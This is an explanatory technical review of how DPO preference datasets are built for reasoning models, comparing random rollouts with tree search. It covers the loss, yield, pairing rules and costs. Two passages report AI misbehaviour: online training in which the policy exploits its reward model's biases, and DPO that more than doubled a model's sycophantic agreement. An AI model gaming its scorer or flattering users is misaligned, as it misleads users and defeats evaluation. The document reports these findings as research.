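# Random rollouts versus structured search for building DPO datasets in reasoning models

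## What a preference dataset is and why the sampling method matters

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. A preference dataset is a collection of such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tried it on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. Developers have since applied it to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before the final answer.

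The preference pairs for a reasoning model usually come from the model itself. A developer has the model attempt a problem several times, scores the attempts, and pairs a good one with a bad one. The attempts can be random rollouts, in which the model writes each solution from start to finish, independently of the others and without guidance. They can also come from structured sampling, in which some procedure decides where or how to sample next. Tree search, for example, branches from partial solutions. Structured sampling is more complex to implement, and it is not obvious that the benefits justify the added complexity.

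### One problem, two solutions

Consider this prompt: "Tickets cost 12 dollars each. A group buys five and gets 10 dollars off the total. How much does the group pay?" A model might produce either of these solutions:

- "Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60 dollars. With 10 dollars off, the group pays 60 − 10 = 50 dollars."
- "Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60 dollars. With 10 dollars off each ticket, the discount is 50 dollars, so the group pays 60 − 50 = 10 dollars."

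Each solution is a trajectory, a complete response from the prompt through the reasoning to the final answer. The model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The probability that the policy gives to response *y* after prompt *x* is written π(*y* | *x*). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.

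The right answer is 50, so a verifier, a program or rule that checks responses, can mark the solution ending in 50 as correct and the one ending in 10 as wrong. The prompt and the two solutions now form a preference pair, with the correct solution as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response.

### The DPO loss

DPO is a shortcut through an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. They then train the policy to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started. The policy maximizes

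$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *r* is the reward, π_ref is the starting policy, KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy for this objective, π\*, has a simple form: take each response's probability under π_ref, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

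$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

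$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here r̂ is the reward that the policy in training implies, a log-ratio like the one above but without the *Z*(*x*) term:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- 𝒟 is the preference dataset, and 𝔼 is the average over its pairs.
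- *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen response and *y_r* the rejected one.
- π_θ is the policy in training, and θ stands for its parameters.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO began.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that the developer picks.

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to the two responses:

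$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[w\,(g_c-g_r)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

Here *g_c* is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and *g_r* is the corresponding gradient for the rejected response.

A training step moves against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight *w* is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to 0 when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

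At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair has a weight of one half. Suppose training then makes the correct ticket solution twice as probable as under the reference, and the wrong one half as probable. With a β of 0.5, the weight falls to one third. With a β of 0.1, it is still about 0.47, and the policy could move much further from the reference before the weight fell substantially. A large β therefore keeps the policy near the reference, while a small one lets it move further away at the risk of over-optimizing, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open Japanese models, used a β of 0.5. Its reference was the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

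Two properties of the loss matter for sampling. The first is that an opening shared by both responses has no effect on the loss. Both ticket solutions begin with the same sentence, so its probability enters both log-ratios and cancels in the subtraction. All of the training signal falls on the text after the solutions diverge. If a pair shares no opening, the signal spreads over both full responses, including steps unrelated to the error.

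The other is that the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. The policy can lower the loss while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided that the rejected one falls faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this effect, known as likelihood displacement, in Pythia-410M, a small open model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several works that attribute it to pairs whose two responses are very similar, though those works measured similarity in different ways. This is a problem for tree search, because branches from one partial solution are similar by construction. Likelihood displacement is also a particular worry in mathematics, where few responses are correct and lost probability can easily end up on wrong ones.

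### The model learns from the pairs it gets

In its basic form, DPO is offline, meaning that the developer collects all the pairs before training starts and the policy generates no new responses during training. The loss has no term for responses outside the dataset. Suppose that a developer samples the ticket problem four times and gets three correct solutions and one with the slip 5 × 12 = 50. DPO will make the multiplication slip less likely. The misreading of the discount may be just as common in the long run, but it did not appear in these samples, so nothing in the data corrects it directly. Likewise, nothing in the data directly reinforces good steps that were never sampled. Lambert describes offline DPO as limited by its dataset's coverage, which gives it a slightly lower ceiling than online methods.

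In a preference dataset, the rejected responses matter as much as the chosen ones. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe an experiment with a student model that scored 76.0% on GSM, a test of school-level word problems. Fine-tuning it on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which was about as good as the student, lowered its score to 70.3%. Fine-tuning it on responses from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model lowered its score to 46.4%. But using DPO to train the student to prefer the 3-billion model's responses over the 1-billion model's raised its score to 81.5%. Geng and Lambert conclude that the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than the absolute quality of the better one.

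*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, found the same with reasoning traces. Continued fine-tuning on responses from Qwen3 32B cut a 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with those same responses preferred over ones from Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 72.9. Both experiments show that the choice of rejected response can determine whether training helps, but neither used the student model's own attempts, so they aren't direct evidence about rollouts or search.

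### Offline, iterative and online DPO

Offline pairs also become outdated as the policy improves, because it stops making some of the mistakes in the dataset and starts making new ones. In iterative DPO, the developer trains on one dataset, builds new pairs from the updated policy's responses, and repeats. In online DPO, the policy generates new responses at every training step.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places these variants on a single scale by *s*, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO has an infinite *s*, online DPO has an *s* of 1, and anything between is "semi-online".

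They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers, pairing a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The untrained model scored 47.4% on the Math500 test, and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Semi-online DPO reached 58.9% with a refresh every 100 updates and 57.2% with one every 10. Fully online DPO scored between 58% and 59%, as did GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the average of a group. The standard errors were between 1 and 2 points, so the semi-online and online methods are hard to tell apart, but all of them clearly beat offline DPO.

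Online DPO, which trains on fresh data, does not always beat offline DPO. *CroCo* (2026) tested both on Danish language tasks with a separate reward model as scorer. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed near the baseline. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the scorer's biases when it trains against live scores. A program that checks answers against a reference is harder to exploit in this way, which may be why the mathematics results look so different.

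When comparing sampling methods, running tree search for three rounds and random rollouts for one makes the datasets differ in freshness as well as in sampling method.

### Generation, scoring and pairing

Building a preference dataset involves three separate choices:

- **Generation** is how the trajectories come about: from which model, how many per prompt, and with or without structure.
- **Scoring** is how the developer decides which trajectories are good. The scorer may be a verifier, a trained reward model, or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade responses).
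- **Pairing** is the rule that picks a chosen and a rejected response from the scored pool. It also sets the contrast, meaning the difference in score between the two.

Actual recipes combine them in quite different ways:

| Recipe | Generation | Scoring | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, general prompts | Four random rollouts per prompt from the fine-tuned model | An LLM judge gives 1 to 10 for helpfulness | Highest against lowest, at least 2 points apart, top score above 6, similar lengths |
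| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Random rollouts from the latest copy of the policy | A verifier compares the answer with the reference | A random correct response against a random incorrect one |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | One response each from a large and a small outside model | None: the larger model counts as better | Large model's response against the small model's |

Only the generation column is about sampling, but the other two can change results on their own. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen2.5-7B and built four datasets from them. The base model averaged 56.7 on four mathematics benchmarks. After one round of DPO, the average was 63.0 with pairs picked by final answer, 62.2 with a reward model that scores whole responses, and 62.8 with one that scores each step. The best result,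 64.0, came from using the step-level scorer and choosing wrong answers with high scores as the rejected responses. The results varied by almost two points without any change in how the model generated its solutions. If a paper introduces tree search and a new scorer together, a two-point gain therefore doesn't show that the search was responsible.

These choices can also have side effects. The DPO data for one version of Olmo 3 combined pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model with pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which is agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO. Training on only the GPT-selected pairs led to a lower rate than training on only the strong-against-weak pairs.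 But the two sets differ in both how the responses were generated and how they were scored, so the comparison does not show which difference affected the rate.

A developer who adopts tree search to generate solutions often ends up with a new scorer and a new pairing rule as well. The search also produces scores for partial solutions, and its branches provide ready-made pairs.

### Where DPO stands in 2026

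For reasoning, DPO is no longer the main method. *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) the dominant approach. In RLVR, the policy generates responses, a verifier checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the change to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The open recipes of 2024 used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. R1 centered on large-scale reinforcement learning, and many 2026 recipes train several specialist models and distill them into one. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers working on checkable reasoning and agent tasks often skip preference tuning entirely.

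DPO is now used mostly as a low-compute stage alongside reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 team tested DPO and RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter model whose benchmark average after SFT was 70.1. DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, RLVR alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by RLVR to 74.1, though these figures come from single runs. *Thomson* (2026) also describes DPO as a warm start before reinforcement learning that takes less compute. The order varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through DPO after reinforcement learning. LLM-jp-4 used no reinforcement learning.

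Tu and colleagues argue for DPO because it needs less compute than reinforcement learning. Six rounds of DPO on a single GPU brought a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to an average of 48.2 on five hard benchmarks, against 48.8 and 47.7 for two models trained with reinforcement learning, one of which had needed 32 GPUs for a day and a half. Lambert thinks that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources to do something stronger. The choice of sampling method therefore matters most to groups with limited compute, for whom the compute needed to build a dataset matters as much as its quality.

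### The question

At equal cost, and with the same scorer, does structured sampling give a better trained model than random rollouts?

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget for generating and scoring text. If a tree search beats four rollouts per problem but generates ten times as much text, the extra data may explain the gain, and forty rollouts might have done as well. A fair comparison also uses the same verifier or judge to label both datasets, and tests the trained models on problems they weren't trained on. Structured sampling can produce more pairs, or pairs that look more instructive, without producing a model that solves more problems.

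## Building pairs from independent random rollouts

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, introduced the recipe that turns random rollouts into preference pairs for reasoning tasks. One round goes as follows:

1. Sample *N* responses to each prompt from the current model. The developer sets a temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A higher temperature gives more varied responses.
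2. Score every response, usually with a verifier in mathematics.
3. Discard the prompts whose responses all have the same score, or scores too close to matter.
4. Pick a chosen and a rejected response for each remaining prompt.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.
6. Stop, or return to step 1 with the newly trained model.

Pang and colleagues tried this on the GSM8K word problems, starting from Llama-2-70B-Chat. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones, so a problem the model never solved could still give pairs. They then formed ten pairs per problem by going through the correct and incorrect solutions in parallel, returning to the top of a list whenever it ran out. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%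 after the next three rounds.

New pairs from the updated model helped more than extra pairs from the old one. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%.

Much of the gain depended on a change to the loss. Pang and colleagues added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

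Here |*y_c*| is the length of the chosen response and α is a weight, which they set to 1. The term counteracts likelihood displacement. Without it, the first round reached only 61.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one round of plain DPO moved accuracy from 12.5% to 12.4%, while one round with the term raised it to 17.7%. *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a shopping assistant that calls software tools, which made the right call 63.8% of the time without the term and 89.2% with it. Tu and colleagues improved their Qwen models with plain DPO, so the term isn't always necessary, but results with and without it are hard to compare.

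### How many problems give a pair

Suppose that each rollout solves a given problem with probability *p*. The rollouts are independent, so all *N* are correct with probability *p^N* and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)*^N*. Neither outcome gives a pair. The chance of at least one correct and one incorrect response is therefore

$$P(\text{pair})=1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

| Solve rate *p* | Rollouts *N* | Chance of a pair | Rollouts spent per usable problem |
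|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 15% | 54 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99% | 8 |
| 0.98 | 8 | 15% | 54 |
| 0.02 | 64 | 73% | 88 |

A very hard problem and a very easy one are equally unlikely to produce a pair, and getting a usable problem of either kind takes almost seven times as many rollouts as getting one that the model solves half the time. Raising *N* to 64 produces pairs for most of the hard problems, but it takes even more rollouts per usable problem.

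A group is most likely to contain both correct and incorrect responses when the solve rate *p* is 0.5, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) notes. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are mixed when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, a figure that corresponds to eight rollouts per group. At *p* = 0.1 or 0.9, the share drops to 57%.

This changes the mix of problems in the dataset. Suppose a set of 900 problems is split equally among solve rates of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. With eight rollouts per problem, about 45 of the hardest problems, 298 of the middle group and 45 of the easiest would give a pair. The middle group would grow from a third of the original set to 77% of the usable problems. With 64 rollouts per problem, it would be 41%.

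Keeping every pair of correct and incorrect responses tilts the dataset further toward problems the model solves about half the time. With *N* rollouts and a solve rate of *p*, a problem yields *N*(*N* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*) pairs on average. For eight rollouts, that is 14 pairs at a solve rate of 0.5 and only 1.1 at 0.02. Using a fixed number of pairs per problem, as in Pang and colleagues' recipe, avoids this, but a rare correct solution is then repeated across many pairs.

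Some of this tilt is welcome, since a model learns little from problems it already solves almost every time. Losing hard problems is more concerning, because the model most needs correction on those.

Real problem sets often have many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that the solve rates of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, follow a U-shaped distribution. It also reports that while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was training, the rollouts for a problem were all right or all wrong 62% of the time with four rollouts, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. These figures come from reinforcement learning with GRPO, but such groups are as useless for GRPO as they are for building DPO pairs, because every response has the same reward. Each doubling of *N* doubles the sampling compute and makes fewer additional problems usable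 than the last. According to the paper's fitted curve, the wasted groups at eight rollouts divide about evenly between problems that are too easy and problems that are too hard.

Sometimes improving the prompt takes less compute than sampling more rollouts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a model with about a billion parameters solved 0.08% of GSM8K problems when the prompt had no worked examples. Most of its responses had the right answer tags but no sensible answer inside them. At that solve rate, 99.4% of groups of eight rollouts are entirely wrong. A different prompt raised the rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups contain both correct and incorrect responses.

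The yield also changes from round to round, because training raises the solve rates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, as the model gave fewer wrong answers. The number fell in the third round even though they had raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3. They made the same change in the later rounds on GSM8K to try to get enough incorrect solutions.

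Some groups look mixed only because of grading errors. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that even a 2% grading error rate makes 15% of all-correct groups of eight look mixed.

The formula applies when each response is scored as right or wrong. A reward model gives finer scores, so almost every prompt has a highest-scoring and a lowest-scoring response. *BEACON* (2025) describes a recipe that uses 16 responses per prompt and drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are identical. This keeps more prompts, but some of the pairs may be based on score differences too small to be meaningful.

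### Which two responses to pair

With a verifier, the usual rule is to pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a small example, trains a model to judge actions in graphical interfaces from screenshots taken before and after each action. It sampled five responses for each of 880 inputs and built 559 pairs, with at most two per input, so at least a third of the inputs gave none.

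Training on such pairs does not always help. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, trained a model to turn questions into database queries. In a version that always wrote out its reasoning, DPO lowered accuracy on the Spider benchmark from 84.6% to 69.1%, though only from 87.1% to 83.3% with a majority vote over eight samples. A version trained to reason only on harder questions improved slightly with DPO, from 85.3% to 86.2%. The experiment does not isolate the cause of the first version's drop.

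With a reward model or an LLM judge, the usual rule is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. This gives the largest available contrast, which grows with the number of samples, *N*. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that training results can get worse as *N* increases.

They worked with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Mistral families. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, they sampled between 5 and 400 responses and scored them with a reward model. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 general questions, and mainly report a win rate corrected for response length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of about 24% before training. When trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, it reached 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9%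 with 20, but 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, they treated the scores for each prompt as roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They picked seven responses per prompt: the highest, the lowest, and the ones closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on each dataset. The best results generally came from pairs whose rejected response was near μ − 2σ.

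A follow-up with 400 samples per prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows the pattern clearly. The chosen response in each of these runs is the highest-scoring of the 400, and only the rejected response differs:

| Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% |
| Near μ | 48.2% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

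Training on pairs with too little contrast works badly, and replacing a fairly poor rejected response with the worst one also lowers performance by seven points.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of *n* scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log *n*), so with hundreds of samples the highest- and lowest-scoring responses are both outliers. Pairing them produced the lowest training loss of the datasets they tracked, but the trained models did worse on the test. Their mathematical argument that such a large gap saturates the DPO loss is less convincing, because it puts the reward model's scores into the loss. The actual loss uses the rewards implied by the policy, which are the same for both responses at the start of training, whatever their scores. The loss curves are better evidence of overfitting. One plausible explanation is that the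 worst of 400 responses is obviously bad, and the policy can learn to avoid it without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

They propose choosing the highest-scoring of all *n* responses and rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that rejected responses scoring anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ work about equally well. Under this rule, results mostly improved as *n* rose from 5 to 200.

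The improvement is small for 80 times as many samples. The study reached 49.1% with 400 samples, compared with 45.2% in its own run with five and 48.2% with five in earlier work by Meng and colleagues. It tested instruction following and used a reward model to score responses. A verifier that marks answers only as right or wrong can't identify the worst response, and a random incorrect solution is usually a typical failure rather than an extreme one. The finding is therefore most relevant to mathematics when a reward model or judge does the scoring.

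Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen response matters far more than the rejected one. If π_c and π_r are the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come, and the two are independent, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

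Suppose β is 1 and the rejected responses are ordinary rollouts from the reference model. Then π_r and π_ref cancel, and the best possible policy is π_c itself. If the chosen response is the best of 16 rollouts, DPO can at most train the policy to respond as well in one attempt as it used to in the best of 16. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

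This result is fairly consistent with Xiao and colleagues' seven-point drop, despite the apparent conflict. Between μ − 2σ and μ, the choice of rejected response changed the win rate by less than a point. It mattered only at the extremes, where the rejected response was either an outlier or almost as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues found that a better chosen response gave a better model even when the gap in quality was held constant. This is harder to reconcile with Geng and Lambert's view that the gap matters more than the quality of the better response.

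Other rules make the choice partly random or add a second criterion. Ge and colleagues accept each candidate pair with probability exp((Δ − Δ_max)/τ), where Δ is the pair's reward gap, Δ_max is the largest gap for that prompt and τ sets how selective the rule is. With τ at 0.1, a pair whose gap is 0.1 below the largest has a 37% chance of acceptance. Their reward subtracts a penalty for long reasoning, and the penalty is larger on prompts that the model usually gets right. Two correct responses can then form a pair, with the shorter one chosen. Similarly, when all 16 rollouts are correct both with and without reasoning, Jang and colleagues prefer a response without it. Such pairs make use of easy prompts, but they teach the model to be brief.

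### The LLM-jp-4 recipe

For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled four rollouts per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. With only four rollouts, this method rarely selects extreme outliers. When responses tied, they picked one chosen response at random from the top scorers and up to two rejected ones from the bottom scorers. If the scores are 9, 9, 5 and 5, for example, one of the 9s is paired with each of the 5s.

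They then dropped every pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. Without such a filter, DPO can teach the model to write longer responses rather than better ones if the better responses in the pairs also tend to be longer. They also instructed the judge not to penalize differences in reasoning length.

Liu and colleagues built a dataset for each of their two models from that model's own responses, with 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The counts vary a lot with reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. For a set of Japanese school mathematics problems, the smaller model produced 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high, and the larger model produced 1,328, 750 and 324. The yield formula would give this pattern if more reasoning and a bigger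 model both push solve rates towards 1. Liu and colleagues don't report the cause, though, and their limit of 64,000 tokens per response may also have removed some high-effort pairs.

### Iterative DPO compared with reinforcement learning

Tu and colleagues used the same basic recipe in a six-round experiment with 8,000 of the harder problems from MATH, pairing correct with incorrect solutions in each round. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on the five benchmarks from 32.0 to 48.2. Progress had nearly stopped after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7, so they raised the temperature to 1.0 for two rounds and to 1.2 for the last.

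On four A800 GPUs, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, so generating the rollouts took at least two thirds of the time. The whole process took about a day on the four GPUs, or three days on one. The DPO run used far less compute than the reinforcement learning model that needed 32 GPUs, and about half the GPU time of the other reinforcement learning model, which took one day on eight A100 GPUs. The three averages are within about a point of each other, which is too close to rank the methods. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer there raises the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points.

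The gains depended heavily on the starting model. In Tu and colleagues' one-round experiment, training on pairs picked by final answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about six points, Qwen2.5-3B's by 4.7, and Llama-3.1-8B's by only 0.3. They suggest that the Llama model lacks habits that DPO could strengthen, such as checking its work and backtracking.

A low yield of correct solutions may be part of the reason. On the MATH-500 test, the Llama model solved 48% of problems at least once in eight attempts, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 88%. If the training problems were similarly hard, eight rollouts would leave about half of them without a correct solution. DPO can still improve Llama models, since Lanchantin and colleagues gained six points with the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

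In the same experiment, training on the pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.2% to 74.2%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, going from 87.8% to 87.6%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not start solving new ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO lacks exploration and may not keep improving with longer training.

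### What whole rollouts leave out

A pair of complete solutions does not show which step went wrong. If a model gets nine steps right and makes a mistake in the tenth, DPO lowers the probability of all ten. The correct solution may also use a different method, and the pair then favors that method as well as the correct answer. With many pairs per problem, good steps appear in both chosen and rejected responses, and the effects on them partly cancel. Hard problems give few pairs, so this cancellation is less likely.

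A model can also reach the right final answer for the wrong reasons. If it guesses blindly among four options, its solve rate is 0.25, and 90% of its groups of eight rollouts will contain both correct and incorrect answers, but every pair built from them would be noise. Pang and colleagues recognized this risk on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, so some correct answers reached by luck are tolerable. *Q-Reflector* similarly warns that a correct verdict in its own pairs does not guarantee a correct explanation.

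The other weakness is that most rollouts go unused. With eight rollouts per problem, one pair from each usable problem, and the 48% of unusable groups measured for Qwen3-1.7B, only about 105 of every 800 rollouts end up in the dataset. The rest are attempts at problems that were too easy or too hard, or spare attempts at the usable ones. To reduce the number of spare attempts, *BEACON* starts with three samples and uses a statistical stopping rule to decide how many more to draw, up to 16.

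However, a stopping rule does not help the model solve problems that are too hard for it. A failed rollout may contain a long stretch of correct work, but the next rollout starts again from the prompt and cannot reuse it. Eight failed attempts produce no pair, whether they go wrong in the first step or the last.

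## Building pairs with tree search and other structured sampling

Tree search lets a new attempt start from the middle of an old one. The prompt is the root of the tree, each node below it is a partial solution, and each branch adds one step of reasoning. A path from the root to a leaf is a complete trajectory. A search can return to a partial solution that was still correct and sample several continuations from there. When one continuation turns out better than another, the two form a sibling pair, a preference pair whose responses differ only after a shared node.

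Most of these methods rely on step values. The step value of a partial solution is the expected score of its completions. For example, if the policy reaches the right answer from that point 70% of the time, the value is 0.7. A search can only estimate this value, usually by sampling a few completions and averaging their scores.

### What counts as a step

Steps are easy to find in short solutions. *Reasoning Paths Optimization* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence as a step. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) prompts the model to number its steps and stops generation whenever the model begins the next number. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that short steps allow finer guidance but create more branches, while long steps keep the tree small but give less precise feedback. In some methods, each node is a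 whole solution and each branch is a rewrite of it, so the tree doesn't show where in a solution an error occurred.

Long reasoning is harder to divide into steps. *Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats each paragraph as a step. A paragraph may set a subgoal, do a calculation, check an earlier result or abandon the approach. The paper uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model that wrote about 4,000 tokens per solution on MATH-500 and 13,500 on the AIME 2024 competition. If a paragraph has about 100 tokens, an AIME solution has about 135 steps, and sampling eight completions from each step would mean over 1,000 completions for a single problem.

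Self-correction also weakens the link between a step's quality and its value. Suppose one branch of the ticket problem contains the slip 5 × 12 = 50 and its sibling has the correct product. For a model that never checks its work, the branch with the slip has a value close to zero. A reasoning model may notice the slip later and redo the multiplication, so both branches usually end in the right answer and have similar values, which makes it hard to tell from final answers which step was better. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by training for brevity. Both continuations in their pairs start from solvable positions and reach the right answer, and the shorter one is the chosen response.

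### Where to branch

Chia and colleagues first sample a correct solution, then branch at every sentence, sampling up to ten continuations from each point until they have one that succeeds and one that fails. If they cannot get both, they drop the problem. Getting both is hard near the end of a solution, where little can still go wrong. If the policy finishes correctly from some point 95% of the time, ten continuations include a failure only 40% of the time.

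For long reasoning, a developer has to pick a few branch points. They can be random or evenly spaced, or they can be places where the model is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *y*_{<*t*} is the text so far. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more alternatives. *BFS-PO* (Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes the shortest correct solution found so far, goes back to its highest-entropy token, and samples a new group of endings from there. It repeats this for three rounds without reusing a branch point. The method trains with reinforcement learning, but the same branching rule could supply pairs for DPO.

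Some evidence suggests that uncertain tokens mark real decisions. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tested this on MATH500 by generating one solution per problem and cutting it at ten places, five where entropy jumped sharply and five from the opposite end of the scale, then sampling 16 new endings from each cut. Endings from the sharp jumps varied more in wording and reached more distinct answers. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) reports that branch points in mathematics cluster at words such as "let", "find" and "suppose", where the model commits to an approach.

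Entropy can also be high when only the wording or layout is undecided. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) therefore applies a second test to candidate tokens, based on the model's attention, to screen out words such as "the" and "it". *TreeAdv* (2026) never branches at formatting tokens on a fixed list.

High-entropy tokens also tend to be close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) shows a solution whose four most uncertain tokens are all in one short segment, so branching there would use nearly the whole search budget on a single passage. Forcing the branch points apart helped, but measuring entropy over whole sentences worked better.

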